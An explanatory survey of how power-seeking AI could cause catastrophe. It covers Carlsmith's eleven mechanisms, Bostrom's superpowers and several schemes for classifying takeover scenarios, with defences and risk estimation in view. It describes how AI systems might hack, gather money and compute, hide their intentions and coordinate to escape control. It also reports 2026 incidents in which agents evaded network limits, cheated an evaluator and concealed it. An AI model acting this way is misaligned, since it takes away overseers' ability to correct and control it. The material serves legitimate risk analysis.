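# Classifying and assessing the mechanisms by which power-seeking AI could cause catastrophe

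## What power-seeking AI is and why analysts list its mechanisms

Power-seeking AI is AI that acts to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from interference because these help with almost any goal. Researchers worry most about highly capable systems that pursue objectives their developers did not intend and compete with people for power to achieve those objectives. If such systems won that competition permanently, nearly all humans would lose their influence over the future, and perhaps their lives.

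Analysts of power-seeking AI often list the means it might use, such as hacking, persuasion or weapons. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists eleven. The list is one step in an argument about existential catastrophe, which means extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future.

### Agents, objectives and power

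An AI agent has more ways to gain power than a chatbot that answers one question and stops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as systems that "can act in the world with limited human oversight". A coding agent, for example, takes a request for a new feature, plans the work, edits the files, runs tests and tries again when the tests fail. People dispute whether such a program really has goals, but the dispute matters little for predicting its behaviour. *Loss of control*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that treating a self-driving car as having the goal of reaching its destination helps people predict what it will do.

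An agent is misaligned when it pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes this from pursuing the right objective badly, as when an agent trying to make money on the stock market misjudges a share price. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examines two ways misalignment can arise. One is specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as written but not the purpose behind it. OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to go in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs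 from it later. One AI was trained on a game where a shiny coin always lay on the way to the finish. It kept chasing the coin after its trainers moved it, and sometimes lost the race. Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming and much weaker evidence for goal misgeneralisation.

Plenty of misaligned behaviour doesn't involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to town A while cutting off town B. People in town B could suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain more control. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted its operators when they tried to remove it. Carlsmith makes this distinction because most technological accidents are passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not work against the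 people cleaning it up.

An agent with a mundane objective might still seek power because some instrumental goals, which are wanted for the sake of something else, serve nearly every final goal. For example, anyone driving to another city needs fuel, whichever city it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will therefore pursue similar instrumental goals, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

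Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one leading to a single final state, such as shutdown, and the other keeping nine different final states within reach. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's objective, and so thinks each of the ten states equally likely to be its favourite, should expect it to choose the second option nine times in ten. Turner and colleagues, whose work Hadshar cites, proved far more generally that in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. However, developers do not draw objectives at random, so the proof concerns incentives and does not establish what any particular trained system will do.

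OpenAI saw something like this in a very simple setting. It trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek in a space with blocks and ramps they could move and lock. It rewarded the seekers only for seeing the hiders, and the hiders only for staying out of sight. Both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even learned to lock away a ramp that was of little direct use to them, because the seekers could have used it to get in. Carlsmith cites the experiment as a rudimentary example and treats convergence in real systems as an empirical question. One of several objections to the thesis is that training might produce agents that never consider plans for gaining power.

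His own argument concerns systems that have three properties together:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning. It forms plans to reach an objective, using a model of how the world works, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness. Its model is good enough to show what would follow from holding power over people and the real world. It could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to prevent its own shutdown, about as well as a person could.

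AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily planning anything itself. The capability threshold is deliberately modest. A system need not beat humans at everything, and several smaller systems working together can meet it. Carlsmith accepts that some systems above this threshold would not be very threatening, so an analyst still has to ask what such a system could accomplish.

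### Cause, mechanism, route and outcome

Discussions of AI risk often list flawed objectives, cyberattacks, takeover and extinction together as if they were the same kind of thing. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them.

A freight company uses an AI agent to schedule its ships. The company wanted goods to arrive on time, but training gave the agent the objective of keeping recorded delays at zero. Managers notice odd entries in the records and plan to retrain it. The agent diverts company money to rent computers and runs copies of itself on them. The copies offer cheap, excellent scheduling to ports and power companies, which come to depend on them. Some years later, governments discover that they cannot shut the copies down without cutting off food and electricity, and the copies use that position to permanently settle every major decision in their own favour.

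| Part | The question | The freight case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why does the system seek power? | It has an unintended objective, and retraining would end its pursuit of that objective |
| Mechanism | By what means does it gain or keep power? | Money, computing power, and the dependence of ports and power companies |
| Route | What sequence of events leads to catastrophe? | Everything from the diverted money to the permanent loss of human decision-making |
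| Outcome | What happens to people in the end? | Disempowerment: they survive, but nearly all of them have lost their influence over the future |

An analyst can change one row and leave much of the rest alone. For example, the agent might want power for its own sake rather than as a means to another goal. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes separate tests for the two motives. In one, evaluators ask a model how it would respond to opportunities for power when it has no obvious task to complete. In the other, they cast it as an agent and look for power-seeking as a step towards finishing a task. Carlsmith sets aside systems that value power for itself and concentrates on instrumental motives, but money and computers would be useful to either kind of system.

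The outcome can also vary, since humans could be disempowered without going extinct or coming under a single ruler. Carlsmith points to chimpanzees, which have no say over the world even though no single human or institution runs it. Many AI systems that compete and cooperate with one another could leave humans in a similar position.

Still, the parts affect one another. How hard power is to get influences who tries to get it. Carlsmith observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but most will never devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company. An agent with good strategic awareness would tend to avoid efforts likely to fail. Mechanisms can also be hard to separate from outcomes. Carlsmith's eleven mechanisms include destructive capacity, which could serve as a threat to coerce people or, if a system used it fully, could be the catastrophe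 itself.

The phrase "loss of control" easily hides these differences. It means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to cover both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it, and the freight case involves some of each. But a company can lose control of an agent without humanity losing control of its future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws this distinction and adds that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, when "it is not always clear how this would happen concretely".

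### What a list of mechanisms is for

Analysts list mechanisms to explain how an AI that seeks power could gain it. An argument that a system would seek power establishes only a motive. Whether the system succeeds depends on its abilities and the strength of the opposition. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on large scales.

Examining each mechanism separately makes its obstacles easier to see. How much an AI could achieve by hacking depends on the cyber defences of the time. Developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. An AI that outperforms the best individual at a task may still lose to a well-equipped organisation, particularly one with trustworthy AI of its own. If every mechanism faced such obstacles, the case that power-seeking AI could cause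 catastrophe would be much weaker, even if there were a strong argument that AI would be motivated to seek power.

Defenders can use the same exercise. In the freight case, an auditor might have caught the missing money, the computer-rental firm might have checked who its customer was, and the ports might have kept staff who could schedule ships by hand. None of these measures requires fixing the agent's objective. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment is sufficient but not necessary for control, since developers might still control an unaligned system through strong enough safety measures.

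Analysts also use lists of mechanisms to estimate risk. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with very large effects, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Mechanisms are most directly relevant to the fifth premise, but they can't establish it on their own, because a system may be able to use a mechanism and have no tendency to do so. For instance, developers might succeed in training a system never to harm people directly, even though it still seeks power in other ways. Analysts therefore distinguish a system's capability (what it is able to do) from its propensity (what it tends to do when it can).

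Carlsmith warns that any such discussion will be "speculative and incomplete", and that real cases would probably involve mechanisms that people are now in a very poor position to anticipate. The list could be missing the mechanism that matters, so finding all eleven entries unconvincing would not prove that AI is safe. He also thinks it quite possible that people would contain and correct even harmful attempts by AI systems to gain power, so a convincing list would not show that catastrophe is likely.

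### What had and had not happened by late 2026

In 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system, but some more recent incidents look like examples. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that no human directed the individual steps.

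Several of these acts match Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking, which include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking and illicit coordination with other AI systems. But the apparent purpose was narrow. According to 80,000 Hours, the models broke into Hugging Face because that was the best way to get the answers to a test. The UN panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it noted that stopping this activity does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents.

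80,000 Hours concludes that AI systems knowingly exploit loopholes, get around restrictions, cheat on tasks and try to avoid detection. It finds no substantial evidence that they systematically try to undermine human control or hold open-ended goals that persist from one prompt to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted in May 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of attempts to undermine human control, although some were watching for them. Most of the OpenAI incident happened after that. 80,000 Hours finds the lack of evidence only somewhat reassuring, because such signs might not appear early in AI development and more advanced systems might hide them better.

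Smaller incidents are common. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The observatory relies on reports that users post on X, so wider use of agents or greater attention to their misbehaviour could explain some of the rise. Most of its cases involve systems escaping the control of their own users, which is far less serious than a situation that nobody can reverse.

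Expert assessments have tended to lag behind events. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, which it defines as leaving no clear path to regaining control, but the evidence behind that judgement dates from before December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, describes recent findings as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", by which they mean how well the evidence supports the claim, not how probable it is. The main weakness they found in the evidence was that experiments in artificial settings may not predict behaviour in real use. They add that responsible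 researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours.

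## Choosing what to classify by

Carlsmith sorts scenarios by mechanism, the means an AI system uses to gain power. Other analysts sort them by what went wrong in training, how fast a takeover happens or who carries it out. The scenarios are often the same, but each scheme groups them differently, which matters because someone looking for a remedy will usually want one that works on a whole group.

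*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells a two-part story that later researchers have classified in different ways. Christiano doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise. In Part 1, people increasingly hand society's work to AI systems and train them on whatever is easy to measure. For instance, a police force wants less crime but trains its system to reduce reported crime. People can correct for such gaps at first, but their judgement later falls behind, and human values gradually lose their influence over society's direction. In Part 2, training also produces systems that seek influence. While these systems are weak, they behave well because pleasing their overseers is the best way to gain influence. Once they are strong, they no longer have this reason to behave well. Then a war or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures among automated systems,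 and people cannot get rid of the powerful ones that remain.

### By technical cause

In 2022 DeepMind's safety team reviewed ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. Its *Threat Model Literature Review* sorts them by technical cause (specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or both) and by how that cause leads to catastrophe, either through misaligned power-seeking or through interactions among many systems. Eight of the ten accounts involve misaligned power-seeking, including Carlsmith's argument and Part 2. Part 1 involves interactions among many systems, as does Andrew Critch's story Production Web, in which automated companies compete to produce more and more until they have used up the water and air that humans need.

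The team wanted to choose between research projects, and sorting by cause suits that purpose. Better feedback might help if trainers rewarded the wrong behaviour, but it might not if they rewarded the right behaviour and the system still learned the wrong goal. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, argues that a description of how people will build powerful AI is crucial if solutions are to apply to real systems. Most other schemes leave out such a description. The grid also shows that none of the ten accounts describes goal misgeneralisation leading to a catastrophe through interacting systems.

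But causes can be hard to tell apart. In one of the ten accounts, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent whose reward is supposed to depend on a room's temperature. At first, the agent cannot tell whether the reward depends on the actual temperature or the sensor's reading. It experiments, learns that the reward depends on the reading, and tampers with the sensor. The DeepMind team classified this as specification gaming, while *Cheat sheet of AI x-risk*, a later comparison of such scenarios, puts it closer to goal misgeneralisation.

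Classifying the accounts by path also involves some judgement. Christiano's original text is ambiguous about whether the systems in Part 1 seek power, though his later comments suggest he imagined they did. The DeepMind team analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because that version differed most from the other accounts. The grid therefore makes the two parts look more different than Christiano may have intended.

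An analyst using this scheme learns very little about means. Two systems in the same box could gain power in completely different ways.

### By shape and tempo

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compare seven well-known scenarios by how they unfold. They define a takeover as AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards making the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables are enough to tell the seven apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many, and what misaligned goals the systems pursue.

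In the classic scenario, a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In "Flash economy", several systems make the same sudden jump and divide the Earth between them. In another scenario, one AI slowly pulls ahead of its rivals by buying more computing hardware and improving itself, and ends up as the only winner. Both parts of Christiano's story are slow and involve many systems, so Clarke and Martin place them close together. The DeepMind team put them on different paths because the systems have different kinds of goals. The systems in Part 1 pursue the flawed measures that people gave them, while those in Part 2 pursue unrelated goals that arose during training, such as avoiding shutdown.

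In the slow scenarios, the systems' goals affect how bad the outcome is. Clarke and Martin give roughly even odds that the systems in Part 1 would leave some humans alone, because their measures of success are detailed enough to register killing everyone. In Production Web, the systems simply maximise output, and extinction is the only likely outcome. The point of no return also comes sooner in Production Web, with more accidents beforehand to warn people. Goals matter much less in the classic fast scenario, because a system that far ahead would seize power whatever it wanted.

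An analyst has to explain a sudden jump in capability if a scenario is fast, or why people would keep deploying dangerous systems for years if it is slow. Clarke and Martin accept that some of their scenarios need unprecedentedly strong competitive pressures. Analysts can't use their scheme to judge how much agency or generality matters, because all seven scenarios involve highly agentic, generally capable systems. Clarke and Martin would welcome more work on takeovers by agentic systems with narrow abilities.

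A scheme can also classify risks by tempo alone. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent AI. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses build up and weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. People usually discuss these disruptions separately from existential risk, and Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile the two discussions.

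An accumulative catastrophe doesn't require any AI system to seek power, so this scheme covers cases that Carlsmith's argument leaves out. But Part 1 fits neither hypothesis well, because nothing abrupt happens in it and society never collapses. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence while life carries on, is hard to place for the same reason.

### By source, conduct or actor

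Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022) presents a tree covering every way AI might contribute to existential catastrophe. Misaligned power-seeking is one branch. Other branches cover cases where AI makes a different danger worse, for example by helping a small group run a permanent totalitarian state or speeding up the development of a deadly technology. Clarke also includes risk factors, such as international conflict and unreliable information, that make humanity less able to deal with other threats.

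The tree is useful to a funder or government deciding how much attention power-seeking AI deserves compared with everything else. It is less useful to someone who has already chosen to study power-seeking, because nearly all their material falls on one branch. Some of its boundaries also depend on how events turn out. A war counts as a risk factor if it only destabilises the world, but as a source of existential catastrophe if it kills everyone. Clarke called the tree a quick attempt and did not find it fully satisfying.

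The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classifies loss of control by what the AI systems do. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In active loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not somebody designed or instructed them to. Defenders can use this distinction to decide whether to watch the AI system or the institutions adopting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the distinction but moves it to a footnote. Its section on loss of control covers only active scenarios, and it discusses similar passive ones partly under risks to human autonomy. Its judgements about "loss of control" may therefore not be directly comparable with those in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers both kinds.

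Some cases are neither active nor passive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without AI gaining any. The distinction also doesn't specify how severe or lasting the loss is. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead bases its taxonomy for emergency responders on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

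Most overviews of AI risk separate misuse, where humans use AI to do harm, from misalignment. In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping that distinction and classifying by "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, such as terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. Defenders often don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. For instance, detecting a system that will one day turn on its developers is technically much like detecting one with a hidden trigger that somebody planted.

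Ngo thinks the size of the coalition matters more. For example, restricting open models looks wise if terrorists are the main people who might build biological weapons with AI. But if the main threat is national militaries, they will have the AI anyway, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Tom Davidson's *AI-enabled coups* gives Ngo's approach some support. Davidson finds that the ways a few people could seize power with AI "largely translate like-for-like" to takeover by AI itself, and that defences such as alignment audits and monitoring help against both.

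The approach works less well for causes. Correcting an AI's objective would not stop a human plotter who had been giving it orders. The approach also has no obvious place for Part 1 in the DeepMind team's version, because nobody in that story is trying to grab power. Ngo concedes that he has no clear classification of the coalitions.

### By several dimensions at once

An analyst can also describe each risk on several scales and avoid choosing between them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Chin uses seven dimensions:

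- Intent: whether someone meant to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether the AI succeeded at something people did not want, or failed at something they did.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or a combination.
- Polarity: whether it involves one agent or several interacting.
- Linearity: whether harm follows a direct chain or arises through feedback and cascades.
- Reach: whether the harm stays mostly with those involved or spills over to others.
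- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Each answer points to protective measures that work across many risks, such as checking customers to guard against intentional harm, or mapping how agents interact to guard against harm from those interactions.

Using this many dimensions makes the classification complex. Six of them have two possible values and entity has three, which makes 192 combinations for six risks. Each extra dimension is also another chance to misclassify a risk. For example, Chin describes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as having "internalized" reach, which means that the harm is mostly confined to those directly involved. That label is strange for weapons that could kill large numbers of bystanders.

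### One scenario under four schemes

Part 2 of Christiano's story has different neighbours depending on the scheme:

| Scheme | Where Part 2 belongs | Its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| *Threat Model Literature Review* | Both technical causes, leading to misaligned power-seeking | Carlsmith's argument, and Ajeya Cotra's scenario in which one company trains a model that later turns against humans |
| Clarke and Martin | Slow, with many systems and goals that arose in training | Part 1 and Production Web |
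| Kasirzadeh | Closest to accumulative | A collapse after years of disinformation and cyberattacks, with no power-seeking AI |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Active loss of control | Sudden takeover by a single superintelligent system |

Both the DeepMind team and Clarke and Martin classified Part 2 themselves. The other two placements are inferences from published definitions, and the accumulative one is debatable. Part 2 has a long build-up, a shock and a cascade, but it ends with AI systems holding power, which goes beyond a collapse.

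The different ways of grouping Part 2 suggest different responses. Grouped with Cotra's scenario, it looks like a problem for the people who train models, but grouped with Production Web, it looks like a problem of competition between companies, which one careful developer could not solve. Kasirzadeh's scheme draws attention to society's ability to absorb shocks, and the active category draws attention to catching systems that evade oversight. All four responses could be worthwhile, but an analyst who used only one scheme might well miss the other three.

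### Tests of a good scheme

A good scheme has categories that don't overlap, covers the field and suits its purpose. Analysts can check for overlap by having two people sort the same scenarios separately and compare results. This would reveal disagreements like the one over the temperature agent. Analysts should also check that people can apply the categories before the outcome is known, which Clarke's treatment of war makes difficult.

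Overlap between categories is sometimes harmless. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, deliberately uses overlapping families of scenarios, including misuse, misalignment and the concentration of power among a few people. Barak wants to spot measures that would reduce one danger but increase another. For example, restricting access to powerful models might prevent misuse but also concentrate power. An analyst can notice that conflict without drawing exact boundaries between the families.

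A classification can cover every case by including a catch-all category. Barak includes one called "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single event is to blame, and guesses that a bad outcome would most likely belong there. That may well be right, but the category gives defenders little to work on. The better-known scenarios, on their own, can leave out a lot. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The median respondent gave only a 50% probability that it had followed the classic superintelligence scenario or either part of Christiano's story.

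Knowing what a classification is for settles most of the remaining arguments. Chin finds the way existing overviews divide up catastrophic risks "fairly subjective". Some variation is reasonable, since a laboratory choosing research projects and a government preparing for emergencies need different groupings. Problems arise when people use a scheme for a purpose it doesn't suit. For example, eight of the ten accounts in the DeepMind review involve misaligned power-seeking. That count reflects what researchers had written about, so it would be a mistake to read it as an 80% probability.

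### Mechanisms for defences, routes for probabilities

Sorting by mechanism is useful for assessing defences because one defence can block the same mechanism in many scenarios. For instance, the customer check in the freight case would hinder an AI that learned the wrong goal, an AI following a criminal's orders, and the criminal themselves. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also matches mitigations to mechanisms, but it covers only AIs whose motives centre on performing well in training and tests.

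Mechanisms are a poor way to divide up the probability of catastrophe because a single catastrophe can involve several of them. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Catastrophes involving hacking account for 8 percentage points and those involving persuasion for 6, with 4 points involving both. Adding 8 and 6 gives 14%, which is more than the total risk because it counts the 4 shared points twice. Overlap is less of a problem in a list of defences, where it leads to some duplicated work.

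Classifying by route avoids the problem if the analyst defines the routes so that no catastrophe can belong to two. Their probabilities then add up to the total if the list is complete. The analyst can also break a route into steps and estimate each one, as Carlsmith does with his premises. The DeepMind team considered this a strength of his argument because it helps people find where they disagree. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that every step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI could cause severe disruption is not proof that people would be unable to recover.

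Defenders can also use routes to find measures that would work at a particular stage. Chin does this by tracing each risk from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that route and leaves other routes open. In the example above, perfect defences against hacking would remove at most 8 of the 10 percentage points. The reduction would probably be smaller, because some of the systems that could no longer hack would turn to persuasion or money.

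## Listing the means by which an AI could gain power

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Carlsmith drew on Bostrom's list in 2021 for his own list of eleven mechanisms, and in 2022 80,000 Hours published seven "techniques", several of them worded much like Carlsmith's entries. The three lists overlap a good deal, but the later writers had read the earlier ones, so the overlap is weak evidence that the lists are complete.

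### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom wanted to describe what a very capable AI could do without giving it a score. If researchers somehow established that a future system had an IQ of 6,455, he points out, they would still have no idea what it could achieve. He instead picked out tasks that matter strategically and asked whether a system would excel at them. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises the six:

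- Intelligence amplification: improving its own intelligence.
- Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: escaping human control, winning support and getting people to do what it wants.
- Hacking: stealing money and hardware, taking over infrastructure and escaping human control.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
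- Economic productivity: making money to spend on gaining control.

A system would not need all six of Bostrom's superpowers at the start. One that was very good at AI research, for example, might use that skill to give itself social skills. In Bostrom's main scenario, an AI improves itself in this way until it has every superpower, makes a long-term plan, hides its intentions, and acts openly once it is strong enough. He also considers a narrower system that excels only at designing new technology, but he is unsure that it could exist, because a good engineer also has to interpret requests, obtain materials and deal with unexpected faults.

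Bostrom's superpowers are all skills. He treats computers, money and factories only as things that a skilled enough system would acquire. That makes sense for the superintelligent systems he had in mind, but Carlsmith's systems need only outperform the best humans at some important tasks. It is an open question whether they could acquire computers and money, so Carlsmith lists these resources separately.

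### Four groups of mechanisms

Carlsmith presents his eleven mechanisms as a single list that mixes skills, possessions and favourable circumstances. They are easier to work with in four groups:

- Access and growth: hacking, compute (computing power) and capability enhancement.
- Power through people: money, human labour and social influence.
- Physical power: automated infrastructure, new technology and destructive capacity.
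- Multipliers: secrecy and coordination, which make other mechanisms more effective but are not sources of power themselves.

The groups roughly match the people who could obstruct each kind of power. Security engineers and data centre owners can obstruct access and growth, while banks, employers and voters can obstruct power through people. Some placements are debatable. Money is grouped with power through people because it only has value while people accept it, even though a system could make money by trading with other machines.

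### Access and growth

Hacking is mostly a way to get other things on the list. A system that could easily break into computers could take money, information, computing power and control of automated equipment. Carlsmith notes that the system would face the cyber defences of its own time, so it would have to be skilled relative to them. 80,000 Hours was less cautious in 2022. It thought a highly advanced AI could probably hack almost any system on Earth, and noted that the Stuxnet virus had destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no internet connection. But Stuxnet beat the defences of 2010, and nobody knows how well defences will keep pace with AI.

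With more compute, a system could run more copies of itself, run faster or train new AI systems. It might buy, rent, steal or manufacture the hardware. Carlsmith expects compute to be widespread in an economy that relies on AI, but also in high demand. Manufacturing the hardware would be slow and expensive, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Capability enhancement means gaining new abilities or strengthening existing ones. 80,000 Hours divides it into better algorithms, more compute and more data, the three inputs of modern AI. Carlsmith points out that a system might be good at improving algorithms but still lack compute and data. Some improvement also takes trial and error in the physical world, where experiments can't be rushed. And if a system was very expensive to train, training a better one could cost even more, although more efficient methods would lower the cost.

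### Power through people

Money can buy many of the other things on the list. An AI system could get it by selling goods and services, investing, stealing, or gaining influence over people who are already rich. How much it could get depends on its starting position, its abilities, and the competition and constraints it faces. The agent in the freight case started from an unusually good position because it already had access to company funds.

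Having money also doesn't guarantee being able to use it, because other people can change the rules. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a share-trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars for its owners. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets permanently before it tolerated such dominance by one trader. That reply may be too confident, since closing the markets would be very costly.

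Human labour matters because an AI system without robots needs people to act for it in the physical world. It could pay people, promise them wealth or health, persuade them or threaten them. Carlsmith says the importance of human labour depends on what work people still do and how much flexible automated equipment the system controls.

Social influence covers effects on society at large. A system might sway political debate, lobby for weaker rules, steer research towards technology it could use, or back particular politicians, companies or terrorists. It might also spread confusion and mistrust so that institutions respond badly. Carlsmith compares some of this to Russia's intervention in the 2016 US election. He gives no specific limit for social influence, but the entry should include one because taking part in a political argument is much easier than changing its outcome. 80,000 Hours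 suggests a partial limit in its discussion of manipulating individuals, where it says that better monitoring makes it harder for an AI to deceive people.

### Physical power

Automated infrastructure includes factories, laboratories, vehicles, electrical grids and weapons systems. An AI could control these more easily than equipment that needs human workers. General-purpose robots and precise, flexible factories would be especially valuable because an AI could use them to build other things. How much power an AI could gain this way depends on how much people have automated, and Carlsmith thinks they may have automated much more by the time such AI exists.

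An AI might develop technology that it cannot otherwise obtain. Better computer hardware, faster manufacturing and advanced weapons would all bring power, but this research can require laboratories, staff and a lot of time. 80,000 Hours adds that the results are hard to predict. An AI about as capable as people might develop things people are already working on, while a far more capable one might invent things nobody has thought of.

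Destructive capacity is the ability to kill or coerce people on a large scale. Carlsmith includes weapons, mass surveillance and confinement, and damage to the food, water, air and climate that people need to survive. An AI might cause such damage through indifference. It might also attack people deliberately, without hating them, because they were competing with it for resources or trying to stop it.

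An AI could have unusual advantages in an armed conflict. It could keep backup copies of itself, and biological weapons would not harm it. It might also be hard to deter, since threats of retaliation work poorly against an enemy whose location is unknown. Humans would have advantages too, such as infrastructure designed mainly for their use.

Carlsmith's main qualification is that an AI system may not need to destroy anything to gain power. It could do so largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. So even if AI could never obtain a devastating weapon, it might still disempower humanity.

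### Multipliers

Secrecy helps an AI gain power because power-seeking is harder once people have noticed it and are trying to stop it. How much it helps depends on how well a system can hide its activities, for how long and from whom. Governments, laboratories, banks and data centres all have some monitoring, and large construction or manufacturing projects are hard to conceal. Carlsmith also thinks that systems might eventually operate openly, with some people supporting or tolerating them. Secrecy would matter much less then.

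Coordination could give AI systems an advantage over human groups, since copies of one system might share information and work together far more effectively than people do. One reason, according to Bostrom, is that the parts of a single AI need not have preferences of their own, so rivals would have nobody to bribe. Human conspirators, by contrast, have to worry about informers and about a smaller faction among them seizing power for itself. Carlsmith can also imagine AI systems with quite different objectives joining forces against humans, though they might compete with one another instead.

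Neither multiplier is worth much alone. A perfectly hidden system with no money, computers or allies is not powerful.

### How the lists compare

The seven techniques that 80,000 Hours listed in 2022 are hacking, gaining financial resources, persuading or coercing humans, gaining broader social influence, developing new technology, scaling up its own capabilities, and developing destructive capacity. Its *Loss of control* profile, as 80,000 Hours revised it in 2026, takes a different approach. It imagines hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level AI working throughout the economy, all secretly sharing the same goals, and describes five advantages they might have over people:

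- Strategic patience: they could wait until their position was overwhelming before revealing their intentions.
- Lack of transparency: they might think too fast, or do work too complex, for people to follow, and might also limit oversight deliberately.
- Numbers and resources: they could redirect what the economy produces, and shutting them down might cause economic collapse.
- Securing independence: they could control computing infrastructure, recruit human allies, keep backup copies and tamper with later AI systems.
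- Technological advantages: they could develop weapons, hack critical infrastructure or invent something that made them militarily superior.

The table matches each of Carlsmith's mechanisms to the closest entry in the other lists. Some matches are approximate.

| Group | Carlsmith (2021) | Bostrom (2014) | 80,000 Hours (2022) | 80,000 Hours (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and growth | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking | Technological advantages |
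| | Compute | Part of hacking and economic productivity | Part of scaling up its own capabilities | Securing independence |
| | Capability enhancement | Intelligence amplification | Scaling up its own capabilities | No entry |
| Power through people | Financial resources | Economic productivity | Gaining financial resources | Numbers and resources |
| | Human labour | Part of social manipulation | Persuading or coercing humans | Part of securing independence |
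| | Social influence | Part of social manipulation | Gaining broader social influence | No entry |
| Physical power | Automated infrastructure | Part of hacking | Part of hacking | Technological advantages |
| | Technology development | Technology research | Developing new technology | Technological advantages |
| | Destructive capacity | Part of technology research | Developing destructive capacity | Technological advantages |
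| Multipliers | Secrecy | No entry | Part of persuading or coercing humans | Lack of transparency |
| | Coordination | No entry | No entry | Numbers and resources |
| Not on Carlsmith's list | | Strategizing | | Strategic patience |

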